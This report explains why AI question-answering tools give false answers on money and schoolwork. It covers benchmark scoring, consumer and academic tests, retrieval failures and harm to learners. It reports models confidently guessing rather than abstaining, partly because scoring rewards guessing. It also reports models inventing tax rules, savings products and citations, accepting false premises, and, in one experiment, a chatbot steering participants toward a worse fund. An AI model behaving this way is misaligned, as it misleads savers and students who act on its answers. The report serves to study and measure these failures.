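# Hallucinated answers from AI question-answering tools in finance and education: why users trust them and how the errors spread

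## What a hallucinated answer is and why tools produce one

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on language models, as do the AI summaries above Google's search results, the assistants inside banking apps and many tutoring programs. People ask these products how much they can pay into a pension, which tax code applies to them, what a set text argues and which articles to cite. Some of the answers are false, and these false answers, commonly called hallucinations, often read as well as true ones.

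A question-answering tool is a product that answers a user's question with text from a language model. The simplest kind, a plain chatbot, answers only from patterns the model learned in training. A chatbot with retrieval first looks up documents or web pages and gives them to the model along with the question; Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews work this way. A purpose-built assistant serves one task or institution and usually draws on a fixed set of material, such as a bank's product terms or a school's curriculum. *Where LLMs Fail* (Choi and Smith, 2026) gives the example of Claude for Teachers, which retrieves content that matches curriculum standards when a teacher asks for a lesson plan.

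The same product can fall into different categories from one question to the next. Laughlin, in *Can you trust AI?*, a guide from the British consumer organisation Which?, points out that web search is often off by default in chatbots that offer it. A user may believe that the chatbot has just checked the tax authority's website when it has not searched the web.

### What counts as a hallucination

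A hallucination is a statement that a language model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its sources. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots in November 2025 what the letters PGGB stand for. Claude's answer was an investment fund that trades on the New York Stock Exchange, ChatGPT's was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", and DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots asked for context or declined to answer.

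AI tools also hallucinate academic sources. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each model gave a different title with a plausible university or year, and none got the title or the year right. A reference to a work that does not exist, like these dissertations, is called a fabricated citation.

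Definitions of hallucination differ on whether a true statement can count as one. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) limits the term to plausible but false statements. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, also include statements that the model's source text does not support, even if they are true. Their example is a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and then adds that Austen completed the manuscript in 1797, a detail absent from the reference text. The wider definition suits tools that are presented as answering from a document. If a pension provider's assistant adds a rule that is not in the scheme booklet, a member who relies on the booklet cannot tell whether the rule is correct.

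Several other kinds of bad answer look much the same to the person who receives them:

- An outdated answer repeats something that used to be true, such as last year's tax threshold. Somewhere there is a real source for it.
- An incomplete answer leaves out a condition that changes what the user should do.
- An arithmetic slip starts from correct figures and miscalculates. Alansari and Luqman give a model that works out 5 + 5 × 5 as 50, when the answer is 30.
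- Acceptance of a false premise happens when the user's question contains a mistaken assumption and the answer builds on it, where a good answer would correct it.
- Deliberate disinformation is false content that somebody wants. A person who instructs a chatbot to write a fake news story gets what they asked for, whereas neither the designer nor the user typically intends a hallucination.

These categories overlap. An old threshold stated as the current one is false and presented as fact, so it also meets the definition of a hallucination, and Alansari and Luqman count the arithmetic slip as one. We separate the categories because the errors have different causes and need different fixes. An outdated answer needs fresher data, an arithmetic slip needs a calculator, and a false premise needs a correction to the question. An omission can also lead to a false statement in the same answer. When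 Which? asked about slow broadband, Google's AI Overview and Meta AI left out that only some providers have signed up to a voluntary code on speeds, and then stated that customers could leave any contract without penalty.

### One question, several kinds of error

In September 2025 Which? put 40 consumer questions to six AI tools and planted mistakes in a few of the questions. One was "How should I invest my £25k annual Isa allowance?" An ISA is a British savings or investment account with tax-free returns, and the law limited how much a person could pay in to £20,000 a year. Laughlin reports that ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice on investing the full £25,000, which could have led a saver to break the tax authority's rules by paying in too much. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure, and Meta AI and Perplexity also suggested what to do with the remaining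 £5,000.

The two failed answers clearly accepted a false premise. They were also incomplete, because they left out the limit, the fact this user most needed. They were not outdated, since the £25,000 came from the testers and not from an old rule, and they contained no calculation error. There is also no sign that the companies intended to deceive.

Whether these answers were hallucinations is harder to settle, because neither tool invented the number. But advice on how to place £25,000 within an annual allowance presents it as fact that the allowance permits that amount, which is false. The answers therefore meet the definition above, though they are unusual in being consistent with what the user wrote. A check that compared them only with the question would have found no error.

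News questions give better evidence of how common this is than a single planted error does. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a February 2026 audit in which researchers altered one detail in each question, for instance by attributing a remark to the wrong person. Four leading models had scored between 88% and 96% on the unaltered multiple-choice questions. On the altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 fell to 19%. The researchers also recorded whether each model flagged the false detail, and found that models could flag it and still answer incorrectly. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 flagged only 59%, but its searches often turned up the true facts anyway. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the percentages are dated. The more useful finding is that a warning in an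 answer does not guarantee that the advice it gives is sound.

### Trust, reliance and misinformation

The effect of a wrong answer depends on how the user treats it. Trust is a user's belief that the tool's answers are correct. Reliance is acting on an answer or adopting it as one's own, with or without that belief. Overreliance is adopting wrong answers. An unsure user can instead suspend judgment by settling on "I don't know." Similarly, a tool abstains when it returns a refusal or "I don't know" instead of an answer.

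People can rely on a tool they don't trust. A saver who thinks chatbots are right about half the time may still copy a chatbot's figure onto a form that is due tonight, because she cannot pay an adviser and would otherwise have to leave the box blank. She is then just as exposed to the chatbot's errors as someone who believes every word. A teacher, by contrast, may think highly of a tool but always look up its answers before using them in class.

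Surveys that ask about both trust in AI tools and reliance on them tend to ask about each separately. In a poll of 4,189 British adults for Which?, 47% of those who search the web with AI trusted the results to a great or reasonable extent, and about one in six respondents said they rely on AI for financial advice. The published figures do not show how far those groups overlap, so we cannot tell how many people rely on tools they distrust. A US result cited by Stanford HAI suggests that some people keep using chatbots after seeing what they think are errors. About half of the adults who get news from chatbots said they had seen information there that they believed was inaccurate.

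Misinformation is false information that is passed on, whether or not anyone means to deceive. A wrong ISA limit given in a private chat with an AI tool affects only the user at first. It becomes misinformation when the user repeats it to a sibling or posts it in a savings forum.

### Likely text and rare facts

The two papers by Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech offer the best-developed explanation of why a program that can write correct sentences about almost anything would produce a false dissertation title. The explanation begins with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. That text has no labels marking statements as true or false. According to OpenAI's summary, the model is given only examples of fluent language and has to approximate the overall pattern.

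Predicting the next word works well for anything regular. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur millions of times, and large models rarely get them wrong. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so if the training text never gives it, the model can't predict it from the rest of the text. But the text contains many sentences in which a name and the words "was born on" are followed by a date, so a date is the likely continuation and the model produces one. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

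The papers turn this into a theorem by comparing two tasks. One is to generate valid statements. The other is to sort statements into valid and invalid, given a mixture that is half valid statements and half random errors. Any language model can do the sorting, because one can count a statement as valid whenever the model assigns it a probability above a fixed threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

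error rate in generating ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. A forecaster is calibrated if their confidence matches their chance of being right, so that it rains on about 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. V/E is also tiny for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the model has no information about a person's birthday, it cannot tell the true date from the false ones, so its sorting error approaches one half and the lower bound on its generating error approaches one. Almost every date it produces for that person will then be wrong.

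To estimate how many facts are in this position, the papers use Alan Turing's idea that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, then roughly a fifth of later birthday questions will concern people whose birthday does not appear in that text, and a freshly pretrained model should give false answers to at least about that share. The result holds even if every sentence in the training text is true. Real training text also contains errors, which can only raise the error rate.

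By this logic, a tool without retrieval should be more reliable on facts that many pages repeat than on facts that appear in one place, such as the exit fee in a single pension scheme's booklet or the reading list for one college module. Many pages repeat the ISA limit, which suggests that missing information was not the problem in the Which? test. The same logic explains fabricated citations less well. Authors, journals and libraries all list the same publication, so few references should appear only once, yet false references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than an ordinary database filled from the same text.

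The theorem applies more narrowly than some of its readers assume. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), states the condition in its title, which is that the model is calibrated. A program that looked up a fixed list of questions in a database and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated as a model of human language, but that would not matter to its users. Developers also train models further after pretraining and before release, partly to remove false statements. This helps, but it is still unclear why it has not helped more.

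### Tests that reward a guess

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model therefore scores higher on average by guessing than by declining to answer. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

Kalai and colleagues propose a different rule. Choose a confidence threshold t between 0 and 1 and write it into the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. Suppose the model's best answer has probability p of being right. Its expected score for answering is

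p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than abstaining when this is greater than zero. Multiplying both sides by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The −pt terms cancel, leaving p > t. The penalty is set so that answering is the better choice only when confidence exceeds the stated threshold.

If p = 0.6 and t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints this penalty as 2, which does not follow from its formula; the 2026 paper has 3.) The expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model does better to abstain. Ordinary scoring has no penalty for wrong answers, so the expected score is 0.6 and the model does better to answer, even though its knowledge is the same. Four out of ten such answers will be wrong, and the scores will not reflect the harm they cause.

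The effect shows up in real models. OpenAI's summary compares two of its own on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

A leaderboard that reports only accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead, though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether accuracy scores would discourage a developer from fixing the problem. They had four leading models answer every SimpleQA question twice and abstain if their two answers disagreed. This cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change. But when the researchers subtracted a point for each wrong answer, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28, which implies that wrong answers fell from about 44% of responses to about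 14%.

The arithmetic is beyond dispute, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the 2025 paper gave no credit for "I don't know". That this explains the hallucinations users meet in finished products is an inference. It assumes that developers select models largely by these scores, which is plausible, but the papers do not trace the effect through any company's training process. One result in the 2026 paper also suggests that incentives at test time are only part of the explanation, and that training may leave a habit of guessing that clear instructions do not remove. When the question included a warning that errors would cost 3 or 9 points, the models abstained more often, but all four still finished with negative scores and would have done better to answer nothing.

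### How much models differ

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a benchmark that counts wrong answers and abstentions separately. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as business, law and health. At launch, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, so its scores cannot be compared directly with the older ones.

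Hallucination rates vary widely among today's models. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon the lowest "hallucination rate", 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. In November the rate for OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was 59%, although Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks the same model second for factual accuracy.

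The name of this measure invites a misreading. A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are false. The firm sets aside every question the model answered correctly and asks what share of the rest it answered wrongly, when it could have abstained or given a partial answer. So the rate describes what a model does when it lacks the right answer. Imagine two models that each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, one with a rate of 4% and the other with 59%, and ignore partial answers:

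| Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 60 | about 2 | about 38 |
| 59% | 60 | about 24 | about 16 |

Both models have the same accuracy, but when they give an answer, the first is wrong about 3% of the time and the second more than a quarter of the time.

The hallucination rate can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that answered 95 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the other five would have a rate of 100%, yet most people would be glad to use it. Claude Fable 5.1 is a milder example. It had the highest accuracy on the October page, 68%, and a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description implies, the model was wrong on about 22% of all questions. That is roughly 69% of those it did not get right, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% is probably not the highest hallucination rate. Gemini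 4 Carbon's figures imply that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and only about 5% wrongly. Whether Claude Fable 5.1 or Gemini 4 Carbon is the better source of answers depends on how serious a mistake would be. For a tax return, Gemini 4 Carbon seems the safer choice.

None of this gives an error rate for questions about ISAs or homework. The benchmark covers business but has no section on personal finance or school subjects, and its questions are deliberately hard. It also measures what a model can recall, so its results apply more to a plain chatbot than to one that searches.

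### When the tool looks things up

Retrieval addresses the problem of rare facts. The tool turns the user's question into a search, collects passages from the web or a set of documents, and gives them to the model along with the question. The model then writes its answer from the passages, which may state a fee that appeared only once in the training text, or never. The answer can still be wrong if the search misses the right passage or the model misuses it.

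An AI tool may rely on a bad source. When Which? asked about the best time to book flights, Google's AI Overview relied on a three-year-old thread on the discussion site Reddit. A tool may also cite a good source but give an answer that departs from it. In reply to another travel question, Copilot listed Which? among its sources but ignored the advice there and used other research. This second failure is harder to catch because a reader who sees a respected name beside an answer has little reason to suspect that the answer came from elsewhere.

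The Stanford audit suggests that chatbots fail to find the right source much more often than they misread it. Its researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about same-day reporting from six regional BBC services and collected 1,497 wrong answers. In 38.8% of these, the tool had found nothing sufficiently relevant. In another 32.7%, it had answered from a source on the same theme that concerned a different fact. When a tool did retrieve a correct source, it almost always took the correct answer from it. These results call for some caution because language models sorted the errors into types and the questions were multiple choice, which spares a tool much of the work of composing an answer. Free-form answers to the same kind of question were 16 to 17 percentage points less accurate.

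A tool can also go wrong by relying on an accurate source from the wrong region. One question in the audit asked, in Hindi, what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, but the chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. All the tools did worst in Hindi, and they cited English Wikipedia more often than any other site for Hindi questions. The researchers sent their queries from servers in the United States, which may have made the tools more likely to use English sources.

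Questions about money and education are especially prone to this kind of substitution, because tax allowances, pension ages and exam rules differ between countries while the terms for them often stay the same. Laughlin found that tools also commonly overlooked differences between the regions of the United Kingdom, particularly on legal questions, so a user in Scotland might receive a correct account of the rules in England. In the Hindi cases, the chatbots gave little or no indication that they had switched to a different source, so a user who did not open the link would have had no reason to doubt that the figure came from the Indian news.

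## How often answers about money are wrong

Published error rates for AI answers about money range from 0% to 99%, depending on the model, the questions and what the testers count as an error. Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026), the largest test of consumer questions, reports a rate of 57% for British personal finance.

Saturn, a London company, sells AI software to more than 750 financial advice firms, according to Randall (2026) in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*. It published the test in September 2026, the same month it was due to launch an AI "operating system" for advice firms, according to Baxter in *Saturn targets £800 advice journey with AI operating system*. Poor results for general chatbots help sell such a product. Saturn's own team also ran the test, so the grading rule deserves a close look, though this commercial interest is not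 a reason to dismiss the figures.

### Saturn's test

Saturn put 121 questions to 18 models and asked each question five times, for a total of 10,890 answers. The topics included debt, student loans, mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax, and the models included free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. For every question, Saturn listed the figures, rules, warnings and deadlines that a good answer had to contain, and it failed any answer that left one out.

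The headline figures leave out one model that its developer has since retired. Randall and Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* report these failure rates:

| Models and questions | Answers that failed |
|---|---|
| All 17 current models | 57% |
| All models, easiest questions | 46% |
| All models, hard questions | 88% |
| Paid models | 49% |
| Free models | 63% |
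| Free models, hard questions | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5 (best model) | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5, hard questions | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (worst model) | 82% |

The easiest questions covered general financial literacy and needed no calculation. The hard ones were multi-part scenarios in which tax rules interacted and the answer depended on precise figures. Two free models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, failed 99% of the time on the hard questions.

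The gap between free and paid models worried Saturn, because people who cannot afford an adviser are also the most likely to use a free chatbot. At 14 percentage points, the gap looks real, but smaller differences between individual models mean much less. With only 121 questions, the margin of error on one model's score could be as wide as nine points either way. Asking each question five times shows whether a model is consistent, but it doesn't increase the number of different questions. Grok 4.5 failed 59% of the time and ChatGPT 5.6 Luna 58%, a difference too small to be a reason for choosing one over the other.

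The 57% average also weights every model equally, regardless of how many people use it, and it depends on how many hard questions Saturn included. It therefore doesn't estimate how often a typical user gets a bad answer.

### What the failures consisted of

A failed answer in this test need not contain a false statement. Randall gives the share of failures in four categories. If Saturn put each failure in only one category, multiplying by 0.57 gives the share of all answers:

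| Type of failure | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete in a way no other category covers | 37.1% | 21.1% |
| Left out a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| Invented a rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Gave outdated guidance | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| All other failures | 36.1% | 20.6% |

More than half of the failures were omissions. Only about 3.5% of answers failed because the model made up a rule.

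The share of answers containing any false statement must be higher than that, since outdated guidance is false too. The last row is harder to interpret because it may include both false statements and omissions. Actuarial Post lists calculation errors, missing risk warnings and ignored tax changes among the faults that Saturn found. The total would be about 5% of answers if none of the failures in the last row involved a false statement, and about 25% if all of them did. This range assumes that the incomplete answers contained no false statements, but Saturn's categories don't show whether that is true.

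So "wrong 57% of the time" overstates how often these models say false things about money, probably by a factor of two or more. But one invented rule in 29 answers is still a lot for someone planning retirement over many conversations. Claude made up a rule that a graduate moving abroad could stop student loan repayments, which could have put that person on higher monthly repayments. Claude Haiku 4.5 made a mistake about pension tax that could have led to a £17,500 charge from the tax authority. A Gemini model told a borrower that a mortgage payment holiday would not affect their credit score, when it can.

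Omissions can do as much damage as false statements. Some models recommended paying off the debts with the highest interest first. This is sound general advice because it minimises the total interest, but it can lead to eviction or a visit from bailiffs for someone who is behind on rent or council tax. An answer that doesn't mention those priority bills is therefore dangerous.

### The Which? tests

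Which? has no AI product to sell to advisers, and it has run two tests of its own. The £25,000 ISA question comes from its 40-question test of September 2025, published that November. The questions covered money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. Researchers used a British internet address and a clean browser each time. Experts, including staff from the organisation's money and legal helplines, marked 228 answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and "ethical responsibility", which included clear warnings to seek professional advice.

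In 2026 Which? put 15 common personal finance questions to the free versions of five tools. Its researchers gave up to 20 marks each for accuracy, honesty, relevance, clarity and ethical responsibility, partly following a framework that Stanford University developed for evaluating language models. The overall scores out of 100 were:

| Tool | 40 questions, 2025 | 15 money questions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
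| Perplexity | 71 | 60 |
| Google AI Overviews | 70 | 63 |
| Gemini | 69 | 68 |
| Copilot | 68 | 66 |
| ChatGPT | 64 | 60 |
| Meta AI | 55 | – |

The score for AI Overviews in 2025 rests on 28 questions, because Google did not show a summary for the other 12.

These scores are average marks, not percentages of correct answers. A clear, relevant answer with one serious error can still get most of the marks. For accuracy alone, average marks in the 2026 test ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini.

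The tools did best when a simple answer was easy to find online. All five correctly described the two main types of equity release, in which older homeowners draw money from the value of their home. Gemini's answer earned 90 marks. The tools also scored well on the value of the state pension and on tips for paying off debt. All five asked for at least the user's salary before settling on a figure for how much the user could borrow for a mortgage.

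When researchers in the 2026 test asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT named a product that does not exist, Copilot quoted inaccurate rates, and the other three tools failed to identify the best ones. Copilot and AI Overviews also gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. ChatGPT sent a user trying to trace a lost pension to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists.

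Other answers applied to the wrong country. The researchers asked about travel insurance for existing medical conditions without saying they were in Britain. ChatGPT and Gemini replied that insurers look back 60 to 180 days. British insurers generally want to know about conditions from at least the past two to five years, so a traveller who followed the American rule could fail to declare an illness. Answers to a question about investing also focused heavily on the US, and several left out the basic advice to hold shares for at least five years.

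The tools also cited poor sources. ChatGPT linked to a Reddit thread for help with council tax, and AI Overviews cited an Instagram reel on ISAs and a YouTube video in which an American enthusiast promoted shares. In the 2025 test, Which? had found that ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to companies that charge high fees for claiming tax refunds, alongside the free government service.

Google, OpenAI and Microsoft responded to both tests. In 2025 all three encouraged users to check answers or sources, and Google added that Gemini recommends consulting a professional on sensitive subjects. In 2026 Google objected that 15 queries were not a representative sample. OpenAI said its own testing with web search switched on had produced different results, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for a licensed adviser. Microsoft said its AI services are not designed to replace professional advice.

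Google's objection is a fair criticism of the rankings. Perplexity came top in 2025 and joint last in 2026, partly because it scored only 47% for ethical responsibility in the later test, and its quality relative to its rivals is unlikely to have changed that much. The objection is weaker against the individual errors, because a single invented savings account shows that a chatbot can make this mistake, even though fifteen questions are too few to show how often it does.

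### Tests with professional finance questions

Academic researchers have mostly tested models on questions that an analyst or a finance student would ask. This work goes back at least to Kang and Liu's *Deficiency of Large Language Models in Finance* (2023), cited in *FinGround* (2026), but the models of that time are now only of historical interest.

*FINTRUST* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what models do when a document lacks the answer. It used 1,000 questions about financial documents with the relevant numbers removed, so that the only right response was "None". The eleven models still gave a figure, and reported being certain of it, in 16% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 38% (Llama 4 Maverick) of cases. Like the Artificial Analysis hallucination rate, these percentages are not the share of all answers that are wrong. A bank's assistant is in a similar position when a customer asks about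 a fee that isn't in the product terms. On a separate set of 800 calculation questions, many based on very long documents, the best model got 64% right.

Specialist training in finance did not solve the problem. Three of the eleven models were built for finance, and they confidently made up figures in 24% to 29% of cases, in the middle of the range. The two smallest of them were also the worst at calculation. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) more directly compares a general model with two versions of it that had extra training on financial material. Both hallucinated considerably more often than the original.

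*AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models correct false premises. Each question opens with a confident falsehood, such as "As we know, cash is the least liquid asset", and then asks something related. A response passes if it makes clear to the reader that the opening claim was false. GPT-5 passed on 96% of 50 basic finance questions and 82% of 50 advanced ones. GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model, matched GPT-5 on the basic questions but fell to 54% on the advanced ones.

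These results look better than the ISA example would suggest, which may be because the falsehoods are of a different type. The benchmark's false claims mostly contradict widely repeated textbook ideas. The £25,000 allowance was a wrong number in an otherwise ordinary request, and nothing in the wording drew attention to it.

The newest models have improved at professional work but still often fail. Vals AI's *Finance Agent* tests AI agents, which can search and calculate over many steps, on the research tasks of a financial analyst. On 19 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 69.5%, ahead of Gemini 4 Neon at 68.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 67.9%. Even the best system fails about three tasks in ten, and each task costs $4.83 to run, far more than a company is likely to spend on a free chatbot's reply.

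### Why the rates differ

Gemini 3.1 Pro's measured accuracy depends heavily on the test. It failed 73% of the time in Saturn's test, the second-worst result. Yet *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) ranks it and Claude Opus 4.6 as the most consistently strong models on personal finance, with near-perfect accuracy on many topics. Since the model is the same, the difference must come largely from the questions and the grading.

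Strict grading alone can produce a very large gap. Suppose that a model gets each required element of an answer right 90% of the time, and that its slips are independent of one another. Under an all-or-nothing rule, an answer that needs n elements passes with probability 0.9ⁿ:

| Required elements | Answers that pass | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53% | 90% |
| 8 | 43% | 90% |
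| 20 | 12% | 90% |

The pass rates are close to Saturn's results for easy questions (54%), all questions (43%) and hard questions (12%). I chose the numbers of elements to produce this match, and each element of Saturn's hard questions is no doubt harder too. But the same answers could score 12% or 90% depending on the scoring rule.

The better rule depends on what the user is about to do. A missing deadline matters little to someone who wants to understand what a pension is, but someone about to withdraw money from one may lose thousands of pounds, even if the answer gets 19 of the 20 elements right. Saturn's rule suits the person making the withdrawal but is too harsh for someone who only wants an explanation.

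Graders also disagree about what counts as a failure. In the false-premise test by Szelestey and colleagues, all six models failed a question that opened with a false remark about the cash-to-revenue ratio and then asked what a high debt-to-equity ratio indicates. A model could explain the debt-to-equity ratio correctly and still fail for ignoring the false remark. The researchers also counted blank and garbled responses as failures. When they removed the questions that had produced such responses, one model's score on basic finance questions rose from 80% to 97%.

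Error counts can also depend heavily on whether they include wrongful refusals. *K-FinHallu* (2026), a benchmark of Korean financial conversations in which the model answers from retrieved documents, counts them as hallucinations, although a needless refusal wastes a customer's time rather than giving them a false figure. GPT-4o made 214 errors by this measure, of which 186 were wrongful refusals. The remaining 28 were fewer than the 44 cases in which Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted something it should have rejected.

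A narrow definition of hallucination can leave errors uncounted. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* sorts hallucinated numbers by how easy they are to detect and finds that the strict measures in common use substantially underestimate the risk. An evaluator looking for obvious contradictions will miss a hallucinated figure that is plausible in size and written in the right style.

Accuracy also depends on the topic. In the benchmark on which Gemini 3.1 Pro did so well, commercial models scored from 40% to 100% on personal income tax planning and from 65% to 100% on retirement planning. Open models, which anyone can download and run, scored from 10% to 30% on tax and from 30% to 55% on retirement. Tax rules vary by country and change often, whereas the case for diversifying a portfolio is much the same everywhere.

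It is harder to assess whether the tool searched the web. OpenAI's reply to Which? implies that search would have prevented some of the errors, and an experiment with the free version of ChatGPT partly supports this. Jenkin (2026), in *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?*, asked it about savings on 10 March 2026. It twice gave £85,000 as the amount the British compensation scheme protects if a bank fails, although the limit had risen to £120,000 the previous December. When Jenkin asked for its source, it gave the new limit and linked to the scheme's website, probably because the request led it to look the figure up.

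Search does not prevent all of these errors, though. AI Overviews summarises search results, yet it still quoted old capital gains tax rates. Jenkin blames ChatGPT's wrong savings rates on its use of out-of-date websites. ChatGPT said that Marcus, a savings bank, paid 4.5% when the rate was 3.75%, a difference of about £188 a year on the £25,000 that Jenkin had asked about. Savings rates can change from week to week, so a tool has to find a page that is current as well as relevant.

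### Advisers, search engines and no advice

Whether a chatbot with a given error rate leaves its users worse off depends on what they would have done without it. Many would not have seen a professional. A typical full course of financial advice in Britain can cost around £2,000, Saturn's founders said at an adviser event reported by Baxter. In the United States, only about 40% of people have worked with a human adviser (Blumberg, 2026).

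*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that human advisers are often expensive, sometimes give poor advice, and can have conflicts of interest. Popular books on personal finance are cheaper but often contain fallacies. Saturn's headline figures include no score for human advisers, so they don't show how the 43% pass rate compares with what advisers would score under the same rule.

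Some studies compare chatbots with professionals on judgment rather than facts. University of Zurich (2025) researchers had bankers score the risk profiles of ten clients, and then had ChatGPT-4 and Bard, both now very old models, score the same clients 16 times each. The bankers' and chatbots' scores did not differ significantly in about half of the cases. The bankers' scores varied more, but the chatbots relied on general rules and missed details about particular clients.

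*Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) compared the portfolios that human advisers and language models recommended for hypothetical clients. King's College London's summary, *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk*, warns against mistaking caution for suitability and recommends that a qualified professional review what the AI drafts. The clients were mainly wealthy, so the study offers little evidence about people who would otherwise have no adviser.

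For that person, the best evidence comes from Choukhmane and colleagues, and it is fairly encouraging. They asked 1,000 American adults to write the requests for advice they would send to a chatbot, and gave these to GPT-5.2. They then used a second model to turn the replies into amounts to save, spend and invest, and simulated people who followed the advice every year of their lives. Virtually all of the simulated people had saved more than $10,000 by the age of 30, whereas many real respondents of all ages had saved little. Nearly all of the simulated people also invested in shares, mostly through diversified funds.

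The advice was weaker on the details. It called for sharp spending cuts after a job loss, even for people with enough savings to avoid them, and for too little spending in retirement. It also relied on round numbers and simple rules. A more detailed request that mentioned lifetime planning reduced some of these problems, so they come partly from what ordinary users think to ask.

This result is compatible with Saturn's. "Save more, and hold a diversified fund" is good advice for most people and would move them closer to what economists recommend, but it would fail Saturn's test if it left out the annual allowance or a tax deadline. Choukhmane and colleagues simulated broad decisions about saving and investing, but not insurance, housing or managing debt, where getting a single rule wrong can be expensive. They also assumed that people would follow the advice, which many won't.

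In an experiment reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Human advisers who were paid to persuade had a significantly smaller effect. The researchers set the chatbot's goal, so the experiment shows how much bad advice can influence people's choices but not how often chatbots give it.

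None of these studies compares a chatbot with an ordinary web search, which many users would probably use instead. Search results are not a safe baseline either. Which? points out that searches for American visas have also turned up advertisements for firms that charge extra. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) notes a related gap in research on how people judge advice, which has seldom compared AI, professionals and online communities in the same financial decision.

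Researchers could fill much of this gap with Saturn's 121 questions. They could give them all to a panel of advisers, to members of the public with a search engine, and to others with no help, then hide who wrote each answer and mark everything by the same rule. I expect the advisers would do better than the chatbots on the hard questions, but I would be surprised if they passed every time, because few people, however well qualified, remember every figure, warning and deadline.

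## What wrong answers do to learners

A student can be harmed just by believing a chatbot's wrong explanation, because later topics build on it and the mistake may not surface before the exam, whereas a saver given a wrong figure usually loses money only by acting on it. Experimental results differ on how much wrong answers harm learners. In one experiment, wrong answers from a chatbot cut learners' scores by half or more. In another, learners whose feedback was wrong every time still improved more than learners who had no feedback.

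### The errors students meet

In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 senior computer engineering students to describe hallucinations they had come across. Wrong or non-existent sources came up most often, in nearly a quarter of the 87 comments about specific problems, followed by invented facts. One student asked for a scientist's biography and received dates, education and achievements, some of them made up. Others described Arduino circuit board code that looked right but didn't work, and a model that reworked a problem to match a student's wrong solution.

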